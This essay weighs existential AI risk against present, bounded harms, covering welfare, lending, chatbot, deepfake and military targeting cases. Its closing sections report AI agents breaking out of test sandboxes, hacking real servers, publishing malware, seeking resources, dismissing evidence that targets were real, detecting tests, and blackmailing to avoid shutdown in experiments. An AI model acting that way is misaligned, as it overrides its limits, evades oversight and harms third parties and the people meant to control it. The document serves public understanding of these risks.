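# Does unregulated AI threaten human survival, or mainly cause more limited ethical harms?

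## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

The dispute over unregulated artificial intelligence (AI) is about what happens when companies and governments build and use AI systems without adequate rules. Some researchers, executives and politicians fear human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Others point to the discrimination, deception and wrongful accusations that AI already causes, and regard extinction as speculation at best. Many people worry about both kinds of harm. "Unregulated" is a loose word, because hardly any use of AI is wholly outside the law. A company that sells an AI product still has to obey general laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination. Much of the argument is over whether such laws are enough.

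The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration relied on risk profiles created with AI systems when it wrongly accused families of fraud and told them to pay back large sums. According to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), tens of thousands of families ended up in poverty, and the agency had replaced human judgment with AI to increase efficiency. Strictly requiring an official to check each accusation might have stopped the error early. But the Dutch state still existed afterwards and could, however late, withdraw accusations, compensate people and change its procedures.

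One feared catastrophe is a takeover of the internet by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. In 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models, working as agents, had broken out of a closed test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. If that happened, people would have to respond without the internet. The US government had introduced a security review for advanced models in August, but the review is voluntary and comes before a model's release, so it does little about agents that escape from a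 company's own tests.

### How bad, how wide, how lasting, how soon

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so an internet takeover of the kind Amodei described would not, by itself, be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, reserved the term for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, described such outcomes as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and sorted them into a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization is trapped in a terrible form, which need not involve any deaths. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord did not mean that only humans count.

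"Permanent" is hard to apply, since people living through a collapse could not know whether their descendants would recover. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on what eventually happens or on humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose a disaster leaves humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of rebuilding, and it does rebuild. The disaster was not an existential catastrophe under the first definition, but it may well have been one under the second. In practice, lawmakers can use only the second, because they have to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

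A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or damage from which humanity as a whole could still recover. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years. He called such events "endurable", but added that this does not make them acceptable and that they could kill many individuals and wipe out persecuted ethnic groups. Amodei's swarm is also a catastrophic risk, unless it leads to something worse.

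Two more terms describe the harms on the other side of the dispute. Immediate harm is harm of any size that AI systems in use today cause to identifiable people or groups. Bounded harm may include deaths, but its extent is limited and it leaves society able to respond, compensate victims and change the rules. The harm in the Dutch affair was both immediate and bounded. A fatal accident with an AI-run machine in 2035 would be bounded but not immediate.

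The everyday terms of the debate conflate how severe a harm is, how widespread it is, how reversible it is and how soon it comes. People tend to use "existential" as if it also meant distant, and to hear "immediate" as if it meant small, but how soon a harm comes doesn't determine how large it is.

How severe a harm is and how many people it affects are separate questions. A medical AI error can kill one patient and affect few others, while a mildly misleading search tool can reach a billion people without seriously harming any of them. A single software flaw can cause harm that is both severe and widespread. Brauner and Chan describe a health system meant to allocate care by need that used past spending to measure need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. Nobody had to intend this, and it happens again at every hospital that uses the same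 design.

Whether a harm is irreversible depends on whether the word is applied to the victims or to society as a whole. A government can return money to a family it wrongly accused, but it cannot return the years the family spent in poverty, and no court can undo a death. Much present harm is therefore already irreversible for its victims. People who call extinction irreversible mean the loss of a whole society, with nobody left outside it to put things right. Both uses of the word are correct, but speakers who switch between them will misunderstand each other.

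The old labels are most out of date on timing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to "near term" because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and because the phrase can make those who care about them sound short-sighted. They object to "long term" because AI that escapes control could do serious harm within a decade, if it has not already. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop both terms. In 2020 the best-regarded forecast put the decisive breakthrough in AI about three decades away, with wide uncertainty; four years later, he notes, estimates were often under ten years. By September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, was claiming that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as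 Gulf News reported. They may be wrong about the date or about the whole danger, but a forecast of extinction within four years concerns the near future, so it can't be rejected on the grounds that the danger is far off.

### What it means for a rule to be missing

People who agree that AI needs more regulation often have different gaps in mind. Sometimes no rule covers the harm. For example, the American review of new models is voluntary, so a company that skips it breaks no law.

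Sometimes a rule exists but nobody enforces it. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, argues in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology executives lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". If she is right, existing laws already provide a good part of the remedy, but nobody is willing to enforce them.

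Rules also sometimes arrive, or take effect, too late to help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A legislature that spent three of those years on a statute would have been working for most of that time on rules for outdated technology.

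The type of gap matters because more enforcement staff can help only where a law already covers the harm, and a new statute won't help if an agency lacks the staff or the will to enforce existing law. Gebru and Amodei both want companies to answer to someone other than themselves, but a government could fully satisfy one of them without addressing the other's complaint.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. It compensates victims and can also prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay will take more care. It requires a victim who can sue, a court to hear the case and a company with enough money to pay. Advance regulation, such as compulsory testing, licences and limits on release, applies before any harm occurs. It does not require a victim, but officials have to judge a danger that has not yet appeared, and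 they may overestimate or underestimate it.

Most proposals for advance regulation aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind much of the alarm of 2023, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall, switch off or repair those copies as it could a model kept on its own computers. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, still considers openness a protection because open models give developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

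### From two research fields to a public quarrel

The dispute began between two research communities, before the current wave of AI products. AI ethics, as Häggström describes it, deals with issues raised by present technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. AI safety focuses on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had joined OpenAI to work on safety, said in November 2022 that he had until recently thought the two names meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this joke is an exaggeration, though less of one than one might wish.

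In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Other researchers replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms that the industry was already causing. Two months after the letter, more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

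Policymakers then moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, a change that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed for the time being. In 2026 the heads of AI companies unexpectedly revived the argument. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that on September 12 Amodei called for slower development, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed the call, all within nine hours.

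### Where people stand

People who consider catastrophe the greater threat rarely deny that AI is causing harm now. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, considers machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, because humanity could lose more. But he also says that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

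People who put present harms first differ in how seriously they take existential risk. Gebru thinks the existential claims are overblown and sees them as marketing for faulty, unreliable products. The Brookings commentary accepts that humanity must eventually face the existential problem, but recommends spending most of the available time and money on more urgent harms until then. That advice relied on a July 2025 judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and Amodei's remark about who now writes the code suggests that such judgements go out of date quickly. Many in this camp also make the distraction argument, which is that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from immediate harms.

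Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the extinction statement, refuse to choose between the two kinds of danger. They trace both to the same causes: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, and competition rewards companies for skipping safety checks. They think independent audits could catch biased systems today and deceptive ones later. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) similarly include both kinds of danger. They would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, and judge each project on its merits.

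Supporters of light regulation doubt that the benefits of new restraints outweigh the drawbacks. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered the September call by arguing that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the call was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

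Gebru, who agrees with Sacks on little else, uses the same phrase about the same companies. Such alliances are common. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, divides the field into "doomers", "realists" and "boosters" and finds that on almost every important issue two groups side against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now, and boosters and doomers agree that the technology is advancing extremely fast. Three groups may be too few, and McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices in *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

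The disagreement has two sources, which the names of the camps tend to hide. The first is a factual question about how likely it is that somebody will build AI agents completely beyond human control. Bristow and colleagues find that the safety community mostly expects this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics community puts the probability near zero for the foreseeable future. The second is a moral question about whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. People can answer these questions independently, so someone may think runaway AI quite likely and still believe that a government should attend first to the families it has wrongly accused.

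## What harm is AI already doing where rules are missing or weak?

Immediate harms are easier to study than catastrophes that have not happened, but it is often unclear how much of the damage AI caused. Official inquiries have settled that question in a few cases. In others, the evidence comes from lawsuits that the companies contest or from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

### Automated decisions on welfare, jobs and credit

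The Dutch benefits affair is the best documented case, because it is old enough that investigators have finished much of their work. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the administration €2.75 million the next year. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

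The model influenced whom officials investigated, a narrower role than many retellings suggest. The ruinous sums came from a harsh reading of benefits law, which the courts upheld for years. Under that reading, a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. AI explains part of the discrimination but little of how severe the harm was. Without the model, officials would probably still have ruined families, though perhaps fewer immigrant ones.

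Dutch law already forbade this use of nationality, but nobody enforced it until the model had been running for about seven years. The state later cancelled debts and offered victims at least €30,000 each.

Evidence on hiring and lending is mostly statistical, so it can show that a group did worse but not which of its members lost a job or a loan because of software. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, gave three language models résumés under different names and measured how well the models matched them to job descriptions. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. No employer took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how many applicants such software has turned away.

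Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest on American mortgages than other borrowers who posed the same risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had similar gaps for one large class of mortgages and smaller gaps for some others. Human loan officers are therefore a poor standard of fairness, and a rule that returned every decision to them might help nobody.

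With access to a system's data, researchers can sometimes measure a flaw precisely. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) had such access to the health care algorithm that used past spending to measure need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health needs of populations*, they calculated that removing the flaw would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A developer can correct such a formula for future patients, but the patients it passed over have already gone without the help.

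Laws against discrimination cover many of these decisions. But rejected applicants seldom learn that software shaped the decision, let alone how it treated other people, so they have little reason to complain. In practice, enforcement depends on researchers or agencies looking for discrimination.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had isolated him from the people who loved him and become his suicide coach. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

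OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Even if correct, these facts don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. The chatbot could have recommended help repeatedly and still made things worse in other messages. He might also have died without ever using it, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

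Tests by outsiders give firmer evidence, but they show only that safeguards could fail, not that a failure led to a death. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write suicide letters with little prompting, as Fortune (2025) reported. Another study that year asked chatbots single questions and did not attempt the long exchanges common among young people who treat a chatbot as a companion, where the families say the harm happened.

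By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The number of suits is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was over a million of its some 800 million weekly users. The chatbot may have comforted some of them and left others in greater danger, but the estimate doesn't measure either effect.

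On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, four months after Florida became the first state to sue the company. They alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Seven of the eight are Republicans, so a general preference for regulation is unlikely to explain the suits. The states rely on consumer protection law and allege that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested its product. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can generally prove deception without proving what caused a particular death.

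OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may date from before that release. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

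The suits also combine present and future harms, which people usually discuss separately. Idaho's lawyers listed "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence, because the states also blame OpenAI for agents that hacked into other companies. The states offer much more evidence for the deaths than for the threat to civilization.

General law applies to chatbots. In an earlier case against another company, Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output. But such a suit begins after someone has died, and it can take years to change a company's behavior. Forty-two attorneys general sued the social media company Meta in 2023, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children.

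### Sexual images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can post images directly to X, Musk's social network. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes and placing them in sexual poses. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical blocks on January 14, according to The Independent.

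The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), which scales up to a total of about three million. The center's total is higher partly because it covers more days and includes men and children.

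Neither figure is the number of victims. Users may have made hundreds of images from one woman's photograph, and some images may show people who agreed to them or who do not exist. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that the center did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, and did not determine whether the people shown had consented.

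The center also estimates that Grok produced 23,000 sexualized images that appear to show minors. This is in some ways the more telling estimate, because consent makes no difference when the person shown is a child. It is rough, since it is scaled up from only about 100 images in the sample, but if the true number were half as large, Grok would still have been producing about a thousand a day.

Causation is much clearer here than in the suicide cases, because users asked for the images and Grok made them. The users share the blame for this misuse, but xAI controlled the tool and could have blocked such requests before it released the feature. The restrictions X added two weeks later show that at least some blocking was feasible.

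Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether Grok's sexualized images broke existing local laws. Many places had rules but applied them too late. X was also slow to respond, given that Grok could make roughly 190 of these images a minute. Even after the January 14 restriction on X, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

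The harm can only be partly undone, because X can delete the images it hosts but not the copies strangers have saved, and victims have no way of finding out who kept one. On January 15, X still hosted 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

### AI-supported targeting and the Minab school

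On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. This is the deadliest of the cases here, and AI's role in it is the most disputed.

In the war on Iran, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

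Early reporting attributed the mistake to people. In March, The New York Times (2026) described preliminary findings that American officers had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that the school building had once belonged to the neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials, that AI would probably have avoided the error. The base had probably been on a target list the American military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have revealed the school.

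Later reporting suggested that AI played a larger part. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff trusted those recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes these findings and notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

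These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct a record, Maven passed the error on, and staff who had minutes for work that once took hours did not catch it. It is unclear whether a slower process would have done any better. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources that officials had been warned repeatedly to recheck old intelligence, and someone with more time might have acted on those warnings. The evidence so far makes AI a plausible contributing cause, but it does not show that the children would have lived if the military had not used Maven.

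Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The UN mission published its own in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports center in another city, Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighboring base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That is compatible with the preliminary American finding that officers aimed at the building because they mistook it for part of the base.

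The laws of war already required the military to take precautions against hitting civilians. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes the failure to do so as apparent, whether or not AI took part. Congress had also created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school site, and linked this to staff cuts. So the main gap was in enforcement, and AI made it more dangerous by increasing the number of targets the remaining staff had to check.

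Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that it matters less whether a person or a machine gave it. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in their AI tools, "so they don't get them".

### Why incident counts do not show how common harm is

Several organizations collect reports of AI harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog that draws largely on news reports, had roughly 1,500 incidents by the time it added the Minab strike as number 1492. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) used the same database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. People often cite such figures as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful, or that it does little harm, since 233 is a small number for the whole world.

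Incident counts support neither conclusion. The database gives the deaths in Minab a single entry, and one entry in the monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, covers some three million Grok images. Adding such entries together produces a number with no clear unit. There is also no measure of total AI use to divide it by. If incidents rise by half in a year while AI use doubles, each use may have become safer.

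Reporting is uneven too. Deaths and famous companies attract journalists, but an applicant rejected by a résumé filter does not know there is anything to report. The Dutch model ran for years before the public heard of it, so a database of news reports would have recorded no harm from it during that time. Growing public interest can instead lead to overcounting, because reporters start to mention AI in stories where they would once have left it out.

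An entry in an incident database also does not prove what it reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* makes this clear by describing a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is less careful. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", calls about three million images non-consensual, although the study behind that number did not establish whether the people shown had consented.

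The databases are still useful for learning how systems fail. To find out how common a harm is, someone has to draw a sample from all uses of a system, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with Grok's images. For most systems, only the operating company has the data needed to draw that sample.

### Which of these harms are bounded?

These harms all appear limited so far, because each left the institutions that could respond to it in place. Dutch voters elected a new parliament two months after their government resigned. American states can sue OpenAI, and X changed Grok's image feature under pressure from governments and the public. The Minab strike was also limited in this sense, though it was grave for the families.

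Amnesty International has called for full reparation for the families in Minab and for prosecutions where the evidence supports them. The United States was able to respond, but nine months after the strike it had not even published an account of what went wrong. If its officers keep checking targets the same way, the same failure can kill people at another site.

Discrimination by automated systems is harder to classify. It has no end date, and a society can respond only to what it detects. Each unfair rejection does limited harm, but nobody knows the total. The claim that many such harms could together weaken a society needs separate treatment. For now, the harm can still be corrected, even where nobody is doing so, because researchers can test these systems and courts can hear complaints.

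Much of what the victims lost cannot be restored, but most of the people who could prevent this from happening again were not harmed. The officers who choose targets, the members of Congress who oversee them and the engineers who built Maven were not in the school in Minab, and they can still change how the military checks a target before it fires.

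## How could unregulated AI lead to a sudden catastrophe?

After the Minab strike, the people who could prevent another one were still alive and had time to act. A sudden catastrophe could kill the people who could respond, or leave them too little time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to human extinction. In one, people use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or cause a disaster with it by accident. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Each route has several steps, and a rule that reliably blocked any one step would block that route. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones.

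### Misuse in biology

The biological route starts with someone who wants to kill many people but doesn't know how. An AI model would have to give them useful help. They would then have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and the resulting pathogen would have to spread faster than health services could contain it.

AI companies take the first of these steps seriously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of the evidence, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models would help.

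The best evidence on the laboratory work comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it.

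So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. Some results suggested that AI helped a little. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

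The trial is reassuring about AI but somewhat less reassuring about how hard the biology is, since five untrained people completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. A dangerous pathogen would have been much harder to obtain and handle. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who might be the more dangerous users. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to discover medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. These were only computer designs, but an expert would have a better chance than a novice of making one.

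The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk assessed in its report as low but not negligible. However, the company was judging its own product, and the rating mostly concerned harm that models might do on their own initiative, so it is weak evidence of what they would do for a determined attacker. According to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary, the international review finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world danger, because such weapons are difficult to make in practice.

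A government could require developers to test models for dangerous biological information before release and to block requests for it. This would work for models that companies run on their own computers, but it would do little about an open-weight model that is already public, because people who download it can remove the safeguards. Rules on materials avoid this weakness, because an attacker needs the materials whichever model they use. For example, a government can require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check each order and customer.

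Even a successful attack would probably not be existential. The pathogen would have to kill almost everyone, including people in very remote places, or damage civilization so badly that the survivors never recovered. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be enough. Neither the trial nor the companies' tests provide evidence on whether an attack could do that much damage.

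### Misuse in cyberspace

A cyberattacker has to find a weakness in software, develop an exploit (a way of using the weakness to do something unauthorized), and use the exploit on an important system before defenders fix the weakness. AI can already help with much of this. When the international review appeared, models could complete half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, up from 10% in early 2024, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the review. Newer models made that figure outdated within months.

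In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and suggested that it was too dangerous for public release. Instead, it gave selected organizations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Skeptics suspected a marketing exercise, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch had not led to a disaster.

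*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence and found that the skeptics were partly right. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models develop exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview.

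The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

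Real attacks also require many steps in a row. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, found significant improvement in simulations of such attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever done so. But as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

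Restricting the release gave defenders time. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary frontier model would have reached its level by about November 2026. But Anthropic chose to restrict the release, and no law would have stopped a less cautious company from releasing an equally capable model to everyone. A rule could require companies to give defenders such a head start, but everyone outside the selected organizations would then have to wait for abilities that are also useful for defense.

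A cyberattack that shut down power, hospitals and payments across a continent could kill a great many people, but engineers would survive to repair the systems. Hacking matters more to the existential argument because AI systems could use it to escape control.

### Loss of control

The usual argument for loss of control, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, begins with a badly specified goal. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that this included his food. An AI system with a faulty goal would also pursue instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as getting money and computing power and ensuring its own survival, since it couldn't finish its task if someone switched it off. Its abilities would then surpass people's, perhaps very quickly if it could improve itself. When people noticed the fault and tried to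 correct it, the system would successfully resist.

There is now plenty of evidence that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests of how well several of its models could hack led to a break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline reached the internet, shared discoveries, divided up the work and took control of outside servers. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that about 1,200 agents took part and left more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had an answer that would have counted,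 but carried on for days because they misunderstood the grading rules. The attack did not improve their scores.

Anthropic found similar behavior in its own models. In four incidents, models that were supposed to be practising on simulated targets attacked real ones. One model deleted a company's records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and gained access to a security company's database. In July Anthropic said the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after a closer investigation found that Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that its targets were real. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

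A law can require developers to test for this kind of behavior before they use a model, but it can't ensure that the model's goals are correct, and such tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehavior this severe.

The evidence on resources and self-preservation is more mixed. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. When Mythos 5 needed to pay for something during its task, it looked for money online, failed to get any, and used a free service instead. Both systems sought resources without being told to, though on a small scale. When the July incidents became public, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported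 that the models had stayed on their assigned tasks. This still appears to be true of Anthropic's models, but the fuller account in August showed that some agents at OpenAI had stopped working on their own task and were collecting access and information that might be useful to the group.

Clear cases of self-preservation come mainly from artificial scenarios. In earlier experiments by Anthropic, models from several companies took harmful actions, including blackmail, in some cases to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and said that newer models no longer did it. If that explanation is correct, the models were imitating stories, not reasoning that survival is useful for any goal. That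 would make the behavior easier to train away, but a capable system could still reach that conclusion by reasoning.

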